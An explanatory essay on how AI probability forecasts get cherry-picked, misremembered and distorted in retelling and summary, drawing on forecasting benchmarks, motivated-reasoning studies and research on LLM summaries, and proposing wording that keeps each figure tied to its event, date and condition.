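# Presenting Uncertain AI Forecasts So That Users Cannot Easily Cherry-Pick Them

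## What a probability forecast says and what can be picked out of it

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of a clearly defined future event, or of each possible value of a future quantity. Examples are "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" and a central bank's spread of possible inflation rates for next year. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought the practice to politics and economics. Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from experts in the 1980s, found that they did barely better than random guessing, and later identified a small group, the "superforecasters", who did much better. Systems built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now make such forecasts too, and the best are about as accurate as the superforecasters.

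An accurate forecast can still mislead people, because someone who quotes or remembers only one part of it may end up with a claim that the whole forecast does not support. Cherry-picking here means using only the part of a forecast that suits a conclusion, whether knowingly or not. The parts available to pick depend on how an AI system arrives at a forecast.

### From a question to a number

Suppose a city plans to expand its port, and someone asks an AI forecaster whether the expansion will open by the end of 2030. The question needs a definition of "open" before anyone can put a probability on it, because the mayor might cut a ribbon in December 2030 and the first cargo ship might dock the following March. Resolution criteria settle such cases in advance by specifying what counts as a Yes, by what date, and usually according to which source. In this example, the answer is Yes if a commercial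 ship has unloaded at the new terminal by 31 December 2030.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, make the criteria part of the formal definition of the task. An event question comes with a resolution criterion and a resolution date τ, and the forecaster reports

P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ,

where Z is 1 if the question resolves Yes and I_t is the information available before time t. If the criteria are loose, two forecasters may be estimating the probability of different Zs. This happens in practice. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording.

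Once the question is precise, the system does research and then reasons about the evidence to estimate a probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments between AI "bots" and people, has published the instructions it gives its own bots. Each bot receives the question, some background, the resolution criteria with their fine print, and a long summary of recent news. It then writes how much time remains, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a short scenario that ends in No, and another that ends in Yes. It gives a probability only in the last line of its answer. The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

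Stronger systems do more research, combine several forecasts, or both. The system that gave 7% on colds sent out three subagents (copies of the model with their own research tasks), took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. The bot that won the spring 2026 tournament runs several research processes in parallel and combines the results of multiple runs, according to its maker. The highest-placed open-source bot takes the median of forecasts from several models. Combining forecasts helps because separate runs err in different directions, but it only works if the individual forecasts are good. In that tournament, the top bot alone trailed the human professionals by 4.51 points per question. Teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2, but much larger teams, which included weaker bots, did clearly worse.

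Suppose the port forecaster runs five times, gets 28%, 33%, 35%, 38% and 44%, and reports the median, 35%. It also explains the figure. Everything hangs on a funding vote, which looks like a coin flip. If funding passes, the chance of opening in time is 60%, and if it does not, 10%:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

The 60% and the 10% are conditional forecasts, meaning each is the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that several forecasting companies already offer them. By the time the user sees "35%", the system has produced five overall probabilities, two conditional ones, and two stories, one in which the port opens and one in which it doesn't.

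### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of p happen in a fraction p of cases. Forecasts of 35% for 100 port projects like this one are calibrated if 35 of the ports open on time. The outcome of a single port can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated, because 35% is compatible with the port opening on time or not.

Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve. The forecaster who says 35% a hundred times need not know anything about any particular port. Suppose a second forecaster waits until the funding votes are in, then gives each of the 50 funded ports a 60% chance of opening and each of the 50 unfunded ones a 10% chance, and 30 of the funded ports and 5 of the unfunded ones open. These forecasts are also calibrated, and they are plainly more useful. Statisticians call them sharper, meaning closer to 0% and 100%.

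The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, reflects both qualities. It is the average, over many questions, of the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 35% scores 0.65² = 0.4225 if the port opens and 0.35² = 0.1225 if it doesn't. Over the hundred ports, the first forecaster averages 0.2275 and the second 0.165.

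It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 35% but announces 60% has an expected score of 0.29 instead of 0.2275. Announcing 10% gives the same expected score as announcing 60%, because it is also 25 points from 35%.

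### How accurate AI forecasts now are

The main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions") and half from data series such as share prices ("dataset questions"). ForecastBench publishes scores on a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always forecasting 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters still led in October 2025, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025).

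In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model read their reasoning and choose a final number. A test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data offer no good reason to think that it does. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In October Harford gave the scores, all far below 100, as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people.

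The institute cautioned that it had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so they and the AI systems had answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for this difference "grows less reliable over time". It added that the margins of error overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

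Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake, but its point about teams is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the market questions, on which both the superforecasters and the ranked AI systems could see a recent market price. The human results come from 39 people who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and cover 57 questions that have since resolved. Of 527 entries on the benchmark, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. A tie on these questions therefore means that each side added as much as the other to a price both could already see.

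In the Metaculus tournaments, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so the human baseline is not out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Two quite different designs thus point to rough equality, and for most purposes a user can treat a good AI forecast like one from a top human forecaster.

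### Two accurate quotations

At a public hearing on a port expansion, a supporter says an AI model gives it a 60% chance of opening by 2030. An opponent says the same model gives it a 10% chance. Both copied their figures correctly from its answer, but neither mentions that the model's forecast for the question being discussed was 35%.

The model's calibration does not prevent this. Of the hundred ports in the example, 35 open, including 30 of the 50 with funding and 5 of the 50 without. Forecasts of 35%, 60% and 10% are therefore all perfectly calibrated, each for its own group of ports. The supporter misleads the hearing by applying the 60% for funded ports to a port that has no funding yet, and an auditor who checked the model's track record would find nothing wrong.

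Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. If the port opens, the supporter's 60% scores better than the model's forecast, 0.16 to 0.4225. If it doesn't, the opponent's 10% scores better, 0.01 to 0.1225. Either way, one partisan will seem to have forecast better than the model. The partisans' habits would show up only over many ports, where each partisan would average 0.29 against the model's 0.2275, and nobody at a hearing about one port tracks those averages.

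Forecasts can also have a good overall record but be biased in the area a user cares about. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

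### What can be picked

Dropping a condition is one way to cherry-pick a forecast. The table gives five more, with lines a model might write about the port.

| What someone picks | The model's answer | The supporter's version | The opponent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end of a range | "Between 20% and 50%" | "As high as 50%" | "As low as 20%" |
| One reading of a word | "There is a real possibility that it opens in time" | Takes this to mean better than even | Takes this to mean a long shot |
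| One scenario | A story in which building finishes in 2029, and one in which the funding vote fails | Tells the first story | Tells the second |
| A result without its condition | "60% if funding passes, 10% if it does not" | "60%" | "10%" |
| A claim without its qualifier | "Planning is on schedule, though most comparable ports opened late" | "Planning is on schedule" | "Most comparable ports opened late" |
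| One answer out of several | Five runs, from 28% to 44% | "44%" | "28%" |

Both sides can quote the sentence with the vague word in full and still disagree about it, because it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Room for interpretation is the set of probabilities a reader could take from a statement without contradicting its wording, and "35%" leaves almost none. When there are several answers, a user can also quote one in full but omit the other four runs, which the audience never saw. A user can get the same effect by asking a chatbot again until it gives a convenient figure.

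Even people who follow the subject closely drop qualifiers. The institute wrote that AI systems had "likely" reached parity, and that its data fitted parity better than an AI lead. Four months later Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and linked to the institute's post. Alexander also cited a tournament, so the stronger wording did not rest on ForecastBench alone, but Alexander left out both the "likely" and the baseline from 2024. Dominus objects to "how the number travels downstream", not to the institute's own claim.

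Publishing only "35%" would remove most of the entries in the table, but it would also remove information that users need. de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome on its own. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. For a port authority, the difference between 60% and 10% is probably the most useful thing in the answer, since it shows how much depends on the vote.

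### Self-deception and deliberate selection

Some people cherry-pick without realizing it. A resident who badly wants the port may read the whole answer, dwell on the 60%, and sincerely report a week later that the forecast was optimistic. This is motivated reading, which means interpreting or weighing a forecast in favor of the conclusion one wants. The motive gap is the difference between how readers with opposite stakes understand the same forecast. If supporters came away thinking the forecast was 60% and opponents thought it was 10%, the motive gap would be 50 percentage points.

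On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was. His political allies were putting money and energy into such a treaty. The forecasters answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, but admitted, "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview." He may be right about the systems, since AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. But readers who have a decent reason to discount a forecast can hardly tell whether they are discounting it for that reason or because they want it to be wrong.

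Other people select on purpose. A campaigner who knows that the answer was 35% and says 60% already understands the forecast, so a clearer explanation would not change what the campaigner says. The listeners need help, because they see only the fragment.

The sincere reader has the full text, so the remedies to try are ones that work during reading, such as putting the 35% first or asking the reader to state the overall chance before going on to the details. Remedies against the campaigner have to work after the text has been cut. A writer can tie each figure to its condition in one short clause, so that a cut is easier to notice, and can keep the complete forecast on a public page where listeners and the campaigner's opponents can look it up. The two aims sometimes conflict, because three paragraphs of careful explanation may help an honest reader but also give the campaigner more sentences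 to choose from.

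## How readers bend a forecast toward what they want

Someone who hopes a port will open on time can bend a forecast in four ways. They may read only the encouraging parts, take a vague phrase in its most hopeful sense, refuse to believe an unwelcome figure, or believe it but act as if they had never seen it. Careful wording and layout can do a lot to prevent the first two, a little to reduce disbelief, and almost nothing to change how people act on a forecast they accept.

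Much of the research starts from a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want. But they also want to be right and to see themselves as objective, so they look for plausible reasons to support those conclusions. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews the work that followed and notes that this bias seems most common when information is ambiguous and therefore easy to interpret as one likes. This is the main reason to expect presentation to matter, since a clear text gives readers fewer plausible reasons to believe what they want.

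The bias begins with what people choose to read. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people, on average, prefer information that suits them and remember it slightly better. The size of this preference varies a lot between studies, partly because some people seek out opposing material to argue with it. A forecaster can put the overall probability in the first line so that even hasty readers see it, but this won't reach people who never open the forecast.

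### Room for interpretation

We can measure how much room a forecast leaves for interpretation. If its wording allows any probability from a to b, two readers can differ by up to b − a without either misreading it. Suppose "likely" can mean anything from 66% to 100%. A supporter can then read "the port is likely to open on time" as nearly certain while an opponent reads it as two chances in three, a difference of up to 34 percentage points. "More likely than not" allows a difference of up to 50 points, and "35%" allows none. These are upper limits. If everyone happens to read "likely" as 80%, supporters and opponents won't differ at all.

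Two readers given a forecast of 35% may still describe it differently. One calls it "a real chance" and the other "probably not", and both descriptions are fair. But they agree on the probability, which they did not when the forecast was worded as "likely". Disagreement can return if either reader repeats the phrase without the number, because the next listener could take "a real chance" to mean many different probabilities.

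### Numbers that readers get wrong

Readers' wishes can also affect how they interpret numbers that have only one correct reading but take work to understand. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results. For some, the table compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The cities with a ban did better, because crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of those without, but the ban looks harmful at first glance because 223 stands out.

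Other participants saw the same numbers as results for a skin cream, and those who were good with numbers did best. When the numbers were about gun control, people more often got the answer right if it suited their politics, and this difference was largest among the most numerate. Kahan and Peters's team concluded that people use their skill selectively, working through the table only when their first impression is unwelcome. The effect became known as motivated numeracy.

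The finding that numerate people are more prone to favor answers that suit their politics has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favored congenial answers, but not that numerate people did so more. A replication with about 3,000 people also found no general effect of numeracy on this bias, although an Australian team did find one. Kahan and Peters suggested that the failed replications came from small samples of easily recruited volunteers. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore tested 2,355 people from a representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was good enough. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy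 helped them equally whether or not the answer was congenial.

Even the general bias does not appear in every study. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found no sign of it among 1,114 people reading tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Overall, the evidence seems to fit a modest bias on some topics. There is little support for the fear that numerate readers will distort a numerical forecast more than others will.

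Better presentation may reduce the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Those with strongly authoritarian and traditional attitudes answered correctly 64% of the time when the answer suited their views and 31% when it did not. When they saw the table again with percentages next to the counts, the figures became 64% and 62%. Among people at the other end of the scale, the difference shrank from 19 points to 13. In an earlier experiment, a written explanation alongside the second table barely reduced the bias. The groups were small, and no control group saw the plain table twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

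Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, report less encouraging results. They used number lines to show 1,000 adults the same kind of data. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but the gain was no larger for gun control than for skin cream, so the number lines helped people understand the data without making them noticeably less partisan.

The safest lesson for forecasters is to calculate the overall probability for readers. If an answer gives the even odds on the funding vote and the 60% and 10% forecasts for its two outcomes, but leaves out the overall 35%, readers have to combine the numbers themselves, and some will just pick whichever number they like.

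### Refusing to believe it

A reader can fully understand a forecast of 35% and still reject it. In the classic demonstration, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty each saw two purported studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it does not. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing, a pattern psychologists call biased assimilation. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) partly explains this pattern. It found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and then judge them weaker.

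Many people cite the 1979 study for a stronger claim, that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and again found substantial biased assimilation, along with some polarization in how people said their attitudes had changed. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that genuine polarization is "a real but infrequent outcome". Readers will probably judge an unwelcome forecast more harshly than a welcome one, but there is no strong reason to expect it to push them further toward their original view.

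A harsher reading need not come from a wish at all. People who support the death penalty often also believe that it deters crime, and anyone with good grounds for a belief has some grounds to suspect a study that contradicts it. Suppose an engineer and an accountant are each 80% sure that an AI system is competent to forecast ports. Both assume that an incompetent system would give a figure below 50% half the time. The engineer, who thinks the project is going well, expects a competent system to go below 50% only one time in ten. The accountant, who has seen the budget, expects it nine times in ten. The system then says 35%. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's confidence in the system falls to

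(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44,

while the accountant's rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88.

The same forecast leaves one reader trusting the system twice as much as the other because they started with different beliefs, even if neither wants a particular result. Whether that difference is reasonable depends on where the beliefs came from. If the engineer has listened only to enthusiastic colleagues, wishful thinking may have shaped the engineer's beliefs before the forecast was read.

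### Telling a wish from a prior belief

What people want and what they already believe usually go together, so an experiment has to separate them. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, did this by asking about 1,000 Americans factual questions on subjects such as crime and climate change. For each question, they gave a number that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the truth was higher, or lower, than their number, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no rational basis for judging the source. They nevertheless thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points), a gap that prior beliefs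 can't easily explain. A preregistered replication confirmed the result.

Another method is to give people a financial stake in one outcome. In an experiment reported in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), a computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and participants saw the color of a ball from it. The urns stood in one of two carts with different mixtures of balls, so the same color could point to X if they were in one cart and to Y if they were in the other. In some rounds X paid more than Y, which gave participants a reason to hope for X but no reason to expect it. Their estimates for X rose by 1.7 points on average. Most participants weighed both possible carts, and their estimates rose by only 0.5 points. About 17% went with whichever cart better explained the color, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. An AI forecast with one story that ends well and one that ends badly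 offers a similar choice, and readers who settle on a single story may be most easily led by their hopes.

Results from other experiments of this kind conflict, including on whether ambiguity strengthens the bias. Qiao cites one experiment in which wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was more ambiguous, and another, on feedback about people's own performance, in which the bias was strongest when people knew exactly how accurate the feedback was and disappeared when they did not. Narrowing the room for interpretation by definition limits how far honest readings can diverge, but it is still unclear how much it weakens wishful thinking.

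### When an AI contradicts its user

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 people with no stake in the answer viewed 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants gave a probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their answer. When the AI agreed with people who were already at least 90% sure, they changed their answers by less than one point on average. When it contradicted people who were nearly certain, they raised their probability from 2.5% to 31.8% if it recommended "Over 21" and lowered it from 97.6% to 77.6% if it recommended "Under 21". People who leaned only slightly against the recommendation changed their answers by about 8 points.

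This is almost the opposite of stubbornness, because the near-certain participants moved too far and the unsure ones didn't move far enough. Half of the participants knew that the AI said "over" for about 83% of people over 21 and, wrongly, for about 30% of people under 21. Given those rates, Bayes' rule would move someone from 2.5% to about 7%, but participants moved to 32%. It would move someone at 45% up by 24 points, but they moved up by only 8. The near-certain participants may not have been as sure as they said, since they typically gave their first answer after four seconds. The recommendation also left 50 points of room for interpretation, because it gave a direction without a probability.

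Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose invented patients and then played them a scripted AI recommendation. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. On a seven-point scale, their confidence rose by 0.96 after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. The researchers interpret this imbalance as confirmation bias, and they also see a tendency to defer to the AI. Deference seems to me the clearer finding, because the 0.09 drop averages two opposite changes. Confidence fell by 0.36 among people who kept their diagnosis, while people who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

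People can respond very differently to forecasts that agree or disagree with their beliefs, even when they don't want either answer to be true. An experiment that only shows an AI forecast to its likely supporters and opponents therefore can't isolate the effect of their wishes. It would have to give people with similar beliefs opposite stakes in the same forecast, then measure how much their responses differ.

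### A forecast of 1%

Scott Alexander's rejection of the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for a US–China treaty on AI shows how hard the distinction is to draw from the outside. The question was precise and even specified enforcement by cryptographic checks on data centers. The figures were unambiguous, and he understood them well enough to have what he calls an "uh oh" moment. He then rejected them, saying he doubted that the systems are good at such questions.

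The objection is reasonable, because developers have tested the systems mainly on elections, wars and other events a year or so away, and a reader with no hopes for the treaty could raise it too. But in the same post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander did not raise it against the systems' forecasts for colds in 2040, which are also far beyond most of their record, after a human forecaster had roughly agreed with them. It would help to know whether he would have raised it if the systems had given the treaty 40%.

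Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants judged a study's methods before they knew its results. Both wishes and prior beliefs affected the judgments. An AI forecaster could apply this idea by reporting how well it has done on similar questions, and how few of them there were, before it gives the probability. Readers would then have to decide how much to trust it before they knew whether they liked the answer. That might make it harder to invent a convenient objection afterwards, though nobody seems to have tested this approach on forecasts. Readers who distrust the source altogether will also distrust its account of its record.

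Alexander could have accepted the 1% and still pursued the treaty. A small chance of a very valuable agreement can be worth money and effort. Two people who both believe the forecast may reasonably disagree about whether this treaty is worth pursuing, and a clearer forecast would not settle that disagreement.

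## What is lost when a forecast is remembered, summarised and quoted

Most people who hear about a forecast never see the text it came from. They hear it from a neighbor who read it last week, or they read a chatbot's summary or a headline. Each retelling can lose information, even when everyone involved is honest, and the losses build on one another. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 700 real stories built on data, from sources likely to contain faults, and traced how problems start in the analysis, the writing or the reader's interpretation and then compound.

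### Remembering a number

A number leaves readers little room for interpretation, but it leaves them more once they have to remember it. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which people read that a traveler had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria on a tropical trip. Some believed the destination was Calcutta and others Honolulu. When they put the risk into words, the Calcutta group tended to choose phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", and the Honolulu group "quite unlikely". When the researchers later asked for the number, the Calcutta group remembered higher ones than the Honolulu group did.

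Nobody in the experiment had a reason to hope that the traveler would fall ill, but people presumably expect more malaria in Calcutta than in Honolulu, and that expectation seems to have affected their memory of the figure. Patt and Schrag don't give the size of the difference. If memory for forecasts works the same way, an engineer who thinks the port project is going well and an accountant who has seen its budget could both read "35%" and remember different numbers a month later.

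### Retelling

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) followed information along 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent, then talked about it with a second person, who talked with a third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations and tracked each one.

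In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units of information. Thirteen of them reached the second person and three reached the last, all distorted. People also added seven units, two of which lasted to the end. Losses were heaviest at the start, and after that each unit had about a 20% chance of being lost at each step. No kind of information lasted significantly longer than the others.

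That rate gives a rough idea of what could happen to a conditional forecast. Suppose people pass on "60%", "if funding passes" and "by the end of 2030" as three separate units, each with an 80% chance of surviving a retelling. After three retellings, the 60% survives in 0.8³ = 51% of cases. The condition and the date both survive in only 0.8⁶ = 26% of those cases, so about three-quarters of the listeners who hear the figure don't hear its condition, its date or both. Wording that led people to repeat either all three units or none would prevent this. The calculation is only an illustration, since real speakers don't forget each unit independently and the conversations were about a chemical's benefits and harms, not about the probabilities of events.

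The slant of a message lasted better than its facts. Moussaïd and colleagues labeled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan, and found that negative sentences survived more often than positive ones. Speakers who thought triclosan was risky tended to drop more of the positive sentences, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners in turn moved toward the slant they heard. With opinions on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), the results roughly fitted this rule:

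new opinion = old opinion + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old opinion)

The negative share excludes neutral sentences. Someone at 0.5 who hears eight negative sentences and two positive ones moves to 0.5 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.635, and will probably pass on a slightly more negative message. The researchers used this rule to simulate longer chains. After 50 retellings, even a balanced message usually became strongly one-sided, and in a group that began with a shared leaning, the message drifted toward that leaning.

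Supporters of the port mostly talk to other supporters, and opponents to other opponents. Each group could end up with its own version of the forecast without anyone meaning to distort it. The motive gap would then be widest among people who had never read the original.

### When an AI writes the summary

Language models also summarise other people's writing. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general; moving a result from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into advice.

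In one example, the original researchers concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, leaving out the dose, the comparison and the time limit. Summarising the forecast "60% by 2030 if funding passes" as "the port is likely to open" would similarly leave out the exact probability, the date and the condition.

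Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of the three kinds. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one, for the newer models Peters and Chin-Yee tested.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
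| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions, and across the whole study it roughly doubled the odds. Setting the models' temperature (the randomness in their choice of words) to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%. For 100 full-length articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

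These rates overstate how often a summary would mislead anyone, because the count includes harmless changes such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages don't describe current models. But newer models in the study mostly did worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume the problem has gone away. Someone who wants a summary of a forecast should probably ask for specifics, such as the overall probability, the date and the condition attached to any other figure, instead of asking the model to be accurate.

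### What newsrooms leave out

Journalists often decide to leave out uncertainty they know about. For *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), Garro, Wisbar and colleagues held a one-day workshop with 11 data journalists from seven newsrooms in Germany and Switzerland. The team had earlier reviewed about 900 articles from 17 outlets and found 75 graphics that explicitly showed uncertainty.

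The journalists said that ranges and error bands crowd a graphic and take extra work that is hard to fit into daily news. They worried that readers would take uncertainty as a sign of unreliable data, or give up and leave the page. They also feared cherry-picking when the subject was elections. They often relied on intuition because they had little evidence about what readers understand. The group was small, and the researchers had looked for journalists with experience showing uncertainty, so newsrooms in general may show it even less.

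One team avoided emphasizing that the ranges for two German parties overlapped in a poll because it wanted readers to see that the center-right Union was ahead of the right-wing AfD. This choice has some merit. Suppose one party polls at 28% and another at 26%, each with a 95% margin of error of two points. The ranges overlap, but if the errors are independent, the first party has about a 92% chance of being ahead. Readers who see the overlap may wrongly conclude that the race is tied, but the ranking alone omits the 8% chance that the second party is ahead. The graphic could avoid both problems by giving the probability that the first party leads.

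Several journalists favored a layered design, with a simple overview and details for readers who click or hover. That works well on the page, but a screenshot captures only the overview. The overview therefore has to include anything readers need to avoid a false conclusion.

### A dispute over a summary

On 23 February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Participants were asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute described the results in a full report and a shorter blog post. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment quotes passages from both and objects to the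 difference between them.

In the blog post, the institute wrote that AI would probably surpass top human forecasters within a few years, "but the significance of that achievement is debated". It called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". The blog post left out the reasons for the debate, which the institute explained in the report. Many respondents thought that AI excelled at questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sports, but struggled with geopolitics. Others pointed out that the human baseline dated from 2024 and that AI developers could make many attempts to beat it.

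Good Judgment replied that "bullish" was the wrong word. It quoted superforecasters' written explanations and argued that many who expected an early AI win also thought it would mean little. One respondent observed that, with enough attempts, some system would pass the mark by chance. For example, if 50 systems each had an independent 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

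The two accounts are compatible, since a forecaster can expect AI to beat a benchmark by 2028 and still have a low opinion of the benchmark. The institute reported the dates correctly and told readers that the significance of those dates was disputed, so Good Judgment goes too far when it says the report tells "a very different story". It has a better case against the word "bullish", because the institute asked about one benchmark and then presented the answer as optimism about automated forecasting in general. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same kind of broadening in AI summaries.

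Good Judgment was also selective. It did not report how many superforecasters raised each objection. It quoted one respondent who thought that the last improvements would be "brutally hard for AI", which is a reason to expect AI to win later but does not justify dismissing an early win. It also described superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI system on market questions, where the superforecasters scored 0.40 and the AI system scored 0.59 (lower is better). The AI system's score was almost 50% higher, but someone on the other side could say that the superforecasters' score was about a third lower.

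A later survey post contains a clearer example of a lost condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), one heading gives experts' "median forecast" for AGI as 2050. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The text below the heading explains that the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The year 2050 is the median date if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

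0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40,

and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. Both figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Still, someone who repeats the heading will make the experts sound more confident than they were.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the condition directly below the heading, so anyone who read on could notice it. Publishing the details has helped before. According to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report and post after an error was found in how it had presented a survey question.

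### Sentences that survive quotation

The heading about AGI could have been shorter and more accurate if it had read "Experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%." Throughout a text, writers can make sure that the shortest passage someone would naturally quote is true on its own. People tend to quote a clause or a sentence, so each sentence that contains a probability should also name the event, the date and any condition.

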